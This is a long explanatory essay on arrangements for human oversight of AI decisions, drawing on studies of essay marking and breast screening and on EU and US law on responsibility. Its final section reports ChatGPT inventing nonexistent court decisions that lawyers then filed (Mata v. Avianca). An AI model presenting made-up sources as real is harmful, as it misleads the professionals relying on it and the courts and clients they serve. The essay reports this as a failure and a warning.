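*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) shows what can happen when people have to start alone and don't have enough time. In the study, 393 people recruited online played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time,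 the last third, throughout, or not at all. The essays earned points for valid arguments and for citing and evaluating the documents.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better, but the differences between individual groups were small enough to be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the effect of timing depended on how much time people had.

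The chatbot had one clear benefit for people who had 30 minutes and got access to it late. They made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Several had argued only against the offer until the chatbot gave them reasons for accepting it.

These participants were not professionals, and writing an essay is different from checking one. Still, the results suggest that if a school makes teachers mark first without giving them more time, they may write down a hasty mark and then have too little time left to use the AI's advice.

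Having the professional and the AI judge independently takes about as long as the professional's unaided work, plus the time to settle disagreements. This suits human-in-the-loop decisions with serious consequences, such as grading final exams. In the co-pilot model the professional already judges first, so the main change is to withhold their answer from the AI until it has produced its own. This change doesn't apply when the AI is used to critique the professional's work, because it has to see that work.

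### Making people think before they accept

Asking for a judgement before showing the AI's answer is one example of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early test with 199 participants, compared three such designs with AI recommendations that came with explanations. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. The designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than those who don't.

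Later work suggests the idea is less dependable. In the PULSE study, the doctors who decided first were still wrong on nearly every case that PULSE got wrong, though some of those cases may have been hard for anyone. The physicians who used CORA had to judge whether each citation supported its answer, but when a citation only looked relevant, they often gave up a correct answer.

The question people have to answer probably matters more than the interruption. A teacher who is asked "Have you checked this mark?" can simply click "yes", but one who is asked "Which sentence in the essay is the main evidence for this score?" has to look for something that could prove the AI wrong. Penda's clinicians in Kenya had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but the software didn't ask why they disagreed. A short reason would have helped a supervisor tell a considered refusal from a careless one.

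Every extra question takes time, and staff who dislike a question will find a quick way past it. An organisation could therefore reserve these questions for a few important decisions, such as failing a student, and test whether the answers become routine. The method suits both the human-in-the-loop and co-pilot models.

### Sending people the cases where they can help

Selective referral saves reviewers' time by letting the AI settle some cases alone. The AI gives each case a score, such as its confidence in a mark or its estimate of cancer risk. The organisation uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold, and sends every case on one side of it to a person.

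Referral can also improve accuracy, because review helps only when the AI is wrong often enough on the cases that people see. Suppose an AI marks 1,000 essays and gets 50 wrong, and 35 of those errors are among the 200 marks in which it has least confidence. As in the earlier example, a teacher who reviews marks corrects 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones.

| The teacher reviews | Errors among them | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong marks at the end |
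|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 50 |
| All 1,000 marks | 50 | 20 | 29 | 59 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| The 200 least confident | 35 | 14 | 5 | 41 |

Here the teacher improves the marking by reviewing a well-chosen fifth of the essays, whereas reviewing all of them makes it worse. Selective review works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors and the teacher is as good at judging difficult essays as ordinary ones.

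It also leaves 15 wrong marks that nobody reviews. The First World War essay could easily be among them, because an AI with no information about the lesson has no basis for flagging its mark as uncertain. A school also needs to review a random sample of the confident marks.

### Breast screening in Sweden, Germany and Spain

The largest tests of this kind of rule come from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. At least one radiologist still read every scan in the AI group, and the AI's risk rating determined only whether a second one did too.

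*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so the number of interval cancers is a better test of screening than the number found. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next appointment or within two years.

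*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that result for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did, but they did not establish a reduction. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

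For every 1,000 women, screening found 1.4 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. The panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Either way, MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist can safely replace two for many scans if an AI chooses which ones.

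*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the AI. The software labelled more than half of the scans "normal". If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed them where to look again. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

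With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for the kinds of scans it was used on, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial. About 60% of the additional cancers were a very early form, confined to the milk ducts, that doesn't always become dangerous. The study doesn't include interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), which take two to three years to follow up.

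The safety net is a good example of AI that gives its result only after a person has judged. It appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts.

The "normal" label is more worrying, because radiologists could see it in their worklist before they opened the scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the label and 30 seconds on scans with neither a label nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among about 155,000 scans that the AI considered normal, or 13 per 100,000. In the group without the AI software, they found 25 among 107,000, or 23 per 100,000. Chance or the radiologists' choice of scans could explain the difference, but so could the label making them look less carefully.

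Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the scans labelled "normal", reading work would fall by 57% and the programme would still find almost 17% more cancers than without AI. A Spanish trial has since tested this kind of rule, with AI settling low-risk scans without a radiologist. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary double reading of the same 31,301 women's scans.

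| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Chose one or two readers | Labelled scans and gave alerts | Settled low-risk scans alone |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Reading work | 44% less | 57% less, by calculation | 64% less |
| Women recalled | No significant rise | Slightly fewer | 15% more |

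The Spanish rule saved the most work and found more cancers, but it also increased the number of women recalled by more than the trial's limit allowed. The increase occurred only with ordinary mammograms, not with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. A clinic can't assume that a rule tested with one type of scan will work as well with another.

Only the Spanish rule is selective referral in the strict sense. The AI handles easy cases independently and people read the rest, which suits work with many similar cases and a reliable way to find mistakes. Its main drawback is the testing needed beforehand and the follow-up afterwards. The Swedish rule suits an organisation that wants a person to look at every case but doesn't always need two.

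### A referral rule for marking

Schools know much less about which of an AI's marks to refer to a person. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI graders on two computer science exams at a Saudi university. Two people had independently graded all 570 students in one exam and all 1,038 in the other. In the first exam, worth 35 points, the two graders differed by 2.61 points on average, while the best AI, a Gemini model, differed from the average of their marks by 1.64.

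That comparison favours the AI, because averaging two graders' marks cancels some of their individual quirks. The researchers therefore also compared the AI with each grader separately, and it still agreed more closely with the graders than they did with each other.

A small change to the instructions could make the grading much less accurate. When the researchers told the AI to be harsh and "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", 14 of 17 openly available models became badly inaccurate on the first exam, and two of them gave every student zero. The strongest commercial models became somewhat harsher but remained usable. On the second exam, the same instruction made seven of the 17 models more accurate, because they had been too generous before.

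A well-meaning teacher could easily add such a sentence, so someone should test the exact instructions on essays that people have already marked, and repeat the test after every change. This protects all the students at once and takes far less time than looking for the same fault essay by essay.

The errors also suggest some referral rules, though a school would have to test them first:

- **Score and comments that don't match.** In two of the failed runs, the AI's written comments gave partial credit on 20% and 43% of the answers to which it had awarded zero. Software could find these contradictions and refer them.
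- **Work on which markers disagree.** After training on about 3,900 marked answers, small models made larger errors on the students whose human graders had also disagreed. The models showed no such pattern before training. A school could have an AI and a teacher mark separately and refer large differences to a second teacher.
- **Marks near a boundary.** Even an average error of less than two points can decide whether a student passes. Essays close to a pass mark or grade boundary deserve a person's attention however confident the AI is.

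A school can also split the marking of each essay between the AI and the teacher. Pooled experiments suggest that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task. The AI could check references and draft comments on structure, while the teacher judges the argument and anything that depends on the lessons. This suits the co-pilot model, but it saves time only if the teacher doesn't redo the AI's part.

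### Keeping reviewers alert

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves and makes fewer errors.

Airport security helps keep human oversight effective by testing screeners as they work. The software on some X-ray machines occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to a picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals that the object was a test, and if they don't, it shows them what they missed. The tests make targets less rare, give screeners feedback, and let the airport measure how many targets they catch.

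A school could do the same by occasionally replacing a sound AI draft with one that contains a known error, such as a score that ignores the marking scheme. The software would have to restore the original draft before any result reached a student. The errors should resemble the AI's real ones, since a teacher who catches an absurd mark may still miss one that is plausible but wrong. Teachers should know that some drafts are tests, because secret tests would look like a trap.

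A teacher who knows that some drafts contain planted errors may start to reject anything slightly unusual and change more correct marks. The school should therefore also include some drafts that several teachers have already agreed are right, and record how often reviewers change them.

One teacher's results will be imprecise. If they catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could be from about 26% to 54%. With 80 out of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Measuring a department over a year makes more sense than ranking teachers each month. Planted tests best suit the human-in-the-loop model and people who supervise a running system through samples. Their main drawback is the staff time needed to prepare and review them.

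Other precautions follow from how people work, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect:

- **A limit on volume.** If proper review takes about 11 minutes an essay, a teacher with two free hours can review ten or eleven. A school that gives them 120 has decided that most will get less. It should set the limit by timing careful reviews, before it promises students a date for their results.
- **Rotation.** Teachers can alternate between reviewing AI marks and other work, and swap classes for a sample of essays. A new reviewer may notice a fault that the usual one has got used to, but won't know what happened in the lessons, so the swap should add a check and not replace the usual teacher.
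- **Practice without AI.** The software could hide the AI's mark on one essay in ten until the teacher has marked it. This gives the teacher some protection against deskilling, and the school gets an independent mark to compare with the AI's.

Rotation and limits on volume matter most in the human-in-the-loop model, where reviewers can end up just approving one case after another. Practice without AI matters in all three models, because even an organisation that lets AI decide alone needs people who can investigate a complaint or take over when the system fails.

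### Letting reviewers see that their work matters

Reviewing an AI's work can be dull, and it is hard to stay careful if the reviews seem to change nothing. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The 159 students on the course used an AI assistant for weekly exercises. Each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and commented on anything the assistant should have done differently. The students had already received the replies, so the tutors were on the loop.

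The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. They also disagreed about what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed that the problem in one chat seemed to be the opposite of the problem in another. Another said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because the job was supposed to be helping students.

After two months, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could use a filter to choose conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

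The filter made the work more interesting, and sharing gave the tutors a sense of community. Nearly all reported a stronger sense of mastery afterwards. But many remained unsure whether their comments had any effect, because the assistant was updated only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't make up for a lack of real influence over the AI.

The study measured how the tutors felt, so it can't show whether they caught more errors. One of the popular changes, letting tutors choose which conversations to read, could make oversight worse. If they choose the most interesting ones, nobody may read the ordinary ones, and the errors they report won't be a good measure of how often the assistant goes wrong. A university could let tutors choose half of their conversations and assign the other half at random.

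Reviewers need feedback on what they missed and on what changed because of what they found. For example, a school could tell its teachers each month which marks students successfully appealed, and which faults in the AI the supplier had corrected. The supplier has to take part, or the faults that teachers report won't be corrected.

### The authority to refuse

A reviewer also has to be free to reject the AI's answer. Reviewers are nearly always formally allowed to, but a teacher with 120 essays to grade by Friday may not have time to reject many. An employer can discourage reviewers from rejecting answers without forbidding it, as Penda risked doing when it ranked clinicians by how many alerts they left unresolved.

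In practice, authority to refuse means a reviewer can send a case back without missing a target and get extra time for a difficult one. Someone also needs the power to stop the whole system, because a reviewer who sees the same error in five essays shouldn't have to correct it in another hundred. In Massachusetts, the teacher's warning would have gone through fewer steps if a named person had been able to pause the scoring.

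Giving reviewers the authority to refuse causes delay, and some refusals will be mistakes. A senior colleague can review a sample of both approvals and refusals, so that neither looks like the safe choice. This authority matters most in the human-in-the-loop model, where nothing is supposed to take effect without the reviewer's approval, but supervisors of independent systems also need the power to stop them.

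### How strong the evidence is

| Arrangement | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested in trials** | | |
| AI chooses whether one or two people read a scan | MASAI | Strong for this type of screening |
| AI settles low-risk cases alone | Spanish screening trial | Good, but more women were recalled |
| Professional judges before seeing the AI's answer | Everett and colleagues; Zhi and colleagues | Mixed, and depends on the time available |
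| Forced reflection | Experiment from 2021 | Moderate for over-reliance, uncertain in daily work |
| **Studied without random assignment** | | |
| Independent judgements, compared afterwards | ScreenTrustCAD | Good in screening, untested in these marking studies |
| Alert only after the professional has judged | PRAIM | Fairly good, from a very large study |
| Reviewers see the effect of their work | Faas and colleagues | Weak: eight tutors, and no count of errors caught |
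| **Mainly reasoned advice** | | |
| Planted test cases | Practice in baggage screening | Plausible, but teachers look for different things |
| Limits on volume, rotation, practice without AI | Research on attention and skill | Plausible |
| Authority to refuse | Experience at Penda and in Massachusetts | Close to essential, but hard to test |

The best results come from breast screening, where programmes handle huge numbers of similar cases and eventually learn who had cancer. A school has fewer cases and often cannot know for certain whether a judgement was right, so it has more reason to measure how well its own arrangement works.

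### What to measure

The most useful comparison is between the errors in the AI's drafts and the errors in the final decisions. A school could have an experienced teacher mark 200 randomly chosen essays without seeing the AI's mark or the reviewer's. For important exams, two teachers should do this, because one teacher's opinion is a poor standard. If the final marks are no closer to these independent marks than the AI's draft marks were, the review isn't making the marking more accurate.

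A random sample of essays may contain too few AI errors to estimate what share reviewers correct. If the AI is wrong on 5% of essays, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten errors. The school can estimate that share by planting drafts with known errors, and can plant correct drafts to measure how often reviewers make them wrong. It should count serious errors separately, since a reviewer who fixes many small ones may still let a student fail unfairly.

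Under selective referral, the school must also check marks that no teacher saw. It should report the error rate for these marks separately, because a low error rate on the referred essays can hide a high one on the rest. Appeals can't replace this check, because they rarely reveal marks that are too high.

Review times take little effort to track and can give an early warning. If the median falls from eight minutes to forty seconds while the essays stay the same length, the school can investigate before the next sample is due. Speed alone should not lead to a penalty, because a fast reviewer may simply be good.

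All these measurements go out of date. The software in the German screening study had ten updates in less than two years, three of which changed the AI itself. In the Saudi exams, a few words in the instructions made a usable grader give everyone zero. A school should repeat its checks whenever the supplier changes the model, a teacher changes the instructions, or the AI starts to mark a new kind of essay.

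## Who is responsible for an error under each model?

Some errors will get through even well-arranged checks, and people will ask who was responsible. They may want to know who caused the error, who could have prevented it, who must explain it to the person harmed, or who pays. These are often different people. In the Massachusetts essay-scoring failure, for example, a technical fault caused the bad scores, a teacher noticed them, the state informed the districts, and the contractor rescored the essays.

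An answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. If a parent asks why an essay got 12 and is told that a teacher approved it, they learn who might have prevented the error, but not what went wrong or whether the mark will change.

### One wrong mark and one missed diagnosis

Suppose the First World War essay now counts towards a final grade. Because the AI had no record of the lesson, the student gets 12 instead of the 14 the work deserved, and misses a university place by one point. In a hospital, an AI reads a chest X-ray and fails to flag a small tumour. Another doctor finds it a year later, after it has grown.

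The table sets out a fair division of duties, judging by what each party controls. The law divides them differently in places.

| Model | Developer | Institution | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Test the AI on cases like these, state its limits, correct faults | Choose a suitable task, check samples, hear appeals, answer for each result | No duty on the individual case, but a supervisor must act on warnings |
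| Human-in-the-loop | The same, and show what information the AI used | Give reviewers time, information and freedom to reject | Examine the case and be able to defend the approval |
| Co-pilot | Give advice that a professional can check | Choose the tool, train staff, let them disagree | Make the judgement and explain it |

Under the independent model, the teacher never saw the essay and could not have prevented the error. The school could have prevented it if it knew that the AI had no lesson records. The developer shares the blame if it sold the system for coursework without mentioning this weakness. Because the school chose to let the AI decide, it should explain the mark and have someone reconsider it.

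Under the human-in-the-loop model, the teacher might have recognised the letter. A teacher who had time to read the essay and didn't deserves part of the blame. But if the school gave the teacher 120 essays on Wednesday and wanted them back by Friday, it took away the teacher's chance to prevent the error, even though the teacher signed off.

Suppose that under the co-pilot model, the teacher settled on 14 and then dropped to 12 when the AI objected that the letter had no source. The teacher knew about the lesson and the AI did not, so the teacher made the error and should explain it.

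Even an excellent AI will miss some tumours. Under the independent model, the hospital may have chosen a well-tested system and used it properly, so that nobody was at fault, but the patient has still lost a year of treatment. The same happens when a careful radiologist misses a tumour that most colleagues would also have missed, and in many countries the patient then gets no compensation. A hospital that adopts independent AI can estimate how many tumours the system will miss, so it could decide in advance to compensate those patients without looking for someone to blame.

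In the human-in-the-loop model, if a radiologist approved the AI's "normal" result, responsibility depends on whether a careful reader could have seen the tumour. In the co-pilot model, the radiologist reads the scan first, and the AI may then flag the tumour. A radiologist who dismisses that flag is in the weakest legal position of all, even if dismissing it was reasonable.

### The moral crumple zone

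*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In this case, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. A routine test two days earlier had left other valves closed, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that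 there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but wrote that the equipment was good enough to keep the accident minor if people hadn't failed. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers who gave them misleading instruments and the managers who had tolerated the blocked pipe for weeks.

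She also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Blaming the driver was only partly misplaced, because federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, who had to monitor a car that seldom required them to intervene.

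A teacher who approves 120 marks in an evening can end up in the same position. Their name is beside every mark, and the supplier can truthfully tell parents that a professional checked each one. Whether the teacher deserves the blame depends on what they could see, how long they had and whether they were free to refuse. Some reviewers will deserve it, because they had real control and neglected to use it.

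### Oversight that protects the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies fail to help and also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who used it.

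In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court relied on judges to make up for the score's weaknesses. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The software's report included a warning that a match was not enough for an arrest, and the police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. That was partly fair, but it drew attention away from whether the police should have been using the software.

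Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan.

His claim that people can't do the job is too sweeping for professional work. The tutors who checked LearnLM's messages corrected factual errors, and some reviewers catch a third or more of an AI's mistakes. But his demand for evidence is still justified, because reviewers vary so much that nobody can assume a particular group is effective.

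Defenders of human oversight reply that a named person with real power is the surest way to get an error put right or compensated. A student can ask a teacher why an essay got 12 and have the mark changed the same day. A patient can question a doctor, complain to a licensing body or claim on the doctor's insurance. Without such a person, the student or patient may have to find out whether the fault lay in the training data, the instructions or the hospital's settings, and the companies that know may refuse to tell them. Public approval of a marking system wouldn't help the student, because it was given before the essay was written.

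This is a good argument for having someone who can reconsider a case, but that person need not be the one who approved it. A school using the independent model could name a teacher to hear appeals, give them time to read the work and let them change any mark. It could also promise to cover the cost of mistakes, so that the teacher could admit an error without having to pay for it. This arrangement fails if the teacher has no real power to change marks. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls this "procedural theater", in which an official remains responsible on paper but relies on the machine in practice.

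### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops or supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The deployer is normally a school, a hospital or a self-employed doctor who buys a system. The strictest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, sets out the provider's duties on oversight. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since teachers who distrusted AI marking still left its harsh marks unchanged.

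The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, such as a school. The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The July amendment left that wording unchanged, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The school must also monitor the system, tell people when it uses AI to make or assist decisions about them, and suspend the system and alert the authorities if it seems to present a serious risk. A school that gives a teacher 120 essays to check and no time to do so would have trouble showing that it had provided the necessary support.

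Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for the patient whose tumour came to light after a year, because a hospital that had already deleted its logs might be unable to find out whether the AI had flagged the scan.

Neither article requires a school to choose one of the three models. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, which could mean approving every case or supervising a running system. Lawmakers required case-by-case checks for one use, remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other uses, compliance depends on what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025)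 notes that clear standards for effective oversight, or for when an overseer has recognised automation bias, remain hard to define. An exam board could therefore lose in court even if it believed it complied.

Much educational assessment is high-risk. The European Commission's list of examples, *Education and vocational training*, includes systems that propose grades for work counting towards a final evaluation. A school therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having a teacher approve the AI's grades. A learning assistant that reports on a student's progress is also high-risk if the teacher uses its reports to decide the final grade. A language app is not high-risk if students choose to use it by themselves and get no certificate at the end.

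Some co-pilot tools may face lighter regulation. The European Commission exempts a tool that checks a teacher's past marking for unusual deviations, as long as a person investigates them and the tool changes no marks. But an AI that suggests a mark for the teacher to consider could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude any system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation from that exemption. Systems that profile people cannot use any of the exemptions, which could exclude a tool that tracks each student's performance.

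None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the July amendment moved the start date for education and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex sets a new start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Under the same regulation, a high-risk system that reached the market before its compliance date must meet these duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private school could therefore buy a marking system in 2027 and keep using it without these duties if the design stayed much the same, while a publicly run school would probably have until 2030. Frequent updates could bring a system under the rules sooner, but it isn't obvious which updates would count as significant.

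### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

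An organisation could seemingly avoid this rule easily by adding a person at the end and saying that the decision was no longer solely automated. A German woman's case tested this argument. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but refused to say which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

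The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

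Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the company that makes the score as well as on the lender. The ruling did not ban credit scores. The CJEU says in its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

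The same reasoning could apply to marking. If teachers approve nearly every AI mark without reading the essay, a court might treat the AI's mark as the decision and the approval as a formality. The court has not ruled on such a case, and a high approval rate wouldn't settle it, because a teacher who reads every essay and agrees with a very good AI has still made the decision. A marking company also differs from SCHUFA if it only processes data on a school's behalf, because the school would then normally keep the duty to explain.

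The EU is revising the GDPR, but the revision is not yet law. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, approved its position on 21 October 2026, and that Parliament had yet to adopt one. The original proposal would have weakened Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that an early Council draft dropped that change.

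### Who pays for an injury

Authorities can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate an injured patient. The most important change for compensation is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the injured person can't prove negligence.

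A patient with a missed tumour could bring a product liability claim against the AI's developer. One missed tumour wouldn't prove that the system was defective, since even a good system misses some. But a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology's complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive also addresses the crumple zone, but only for payment. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person even if someone else's action or omission contributed to the harm. If a defective AI missed the tumour and a tired radiologist approved the result, the patient can still claim the full amount from the developer. The developer may then try to recover part of it from the hospital, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

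The new law helps the student much less. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it normally excludes a missed university place. Claims against schools, hospitals and individual professionals still fall largely under national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A quick and honest appeal would probably help the student more than a lawsuit.

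### Rules that choose a model

The EU's laws mostly regulate how institutions use AI, whatever model they choose. Some American states go further and choose the model themselves.

In August 2025 Illinois banned independent AI therapy. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and the professional may not let an AI make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate therapeutically with clients. An AI may draft a treatment plan, but the professional must review and approve it, as in the human-in-the-loop model. The professional may also use AI for notes and other support, with the client's consent if a session is recorded. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

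Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually, using independent medical judgement, before a health insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary. The director can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source, according to Knight in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the health-software company CureIS. The rule doesn't apply to approvals, so an insurer could let software approve easy claims and send possible refusals to a doctor. This is a form of selective referral based on who would be harmed rather than on how confident the AI is.

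Arizona's approach has a clear advantage for patients, who rarely complain about a wrong approval. It suits education less well, because if a school required a teacher to review only failing marks, nobody would check an essay that passed with 12 but deserved 14.

The American Medical Association's policy on payment holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for the system's failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. The company that makes IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, has malpractice insurance for it. The policy is in doctors' interest because it moves lawsuits away from them, but it is also fair, because under the independent model no doctor has seen the case. The policy also gives developers a reason to prefer the other two models, in which a doctor's decision comes between the software and the patient.

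| Rule | What it does to the independent model | What it requires of a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Bans it | Approve AI treatment plans and conduct the therapy |
| Arizona, insurance | Bans it for denials on medical grounds | Judge each such denial independently |
| Ofqual, exams in England | Bans AI as the only marker | Take part in marking, though not necessarily on every script |
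| Utah, prescriptions | Allows it in stages within two pilots | Approve the first cases, then check afterwards |
| American Medical Association policy | Makes the developer liable | Nothing on cases that the AI decides alone |

Each rule prevents some mistakes and allows others. The Illinois ban protects people from bad advice from a machine, but it removes an option for those who can't find or afford a therapist.

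### Lawyers and invented citations

If a lawyer files a document that cites cases a chatbot made up, courts already hold the person who signed it responsible.

The leading case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Steven Schwartz, who represented a man suing the airline, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it gave him several court decisions that didn't exist. He wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge couldn't find the decisions, Schwartz and LoDuca at first stood by them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

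By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 such cases worldwide, many involving people who represented themselves. The true number is presumably higher, because the database can include only cases in which somebody noticed the invented citations.

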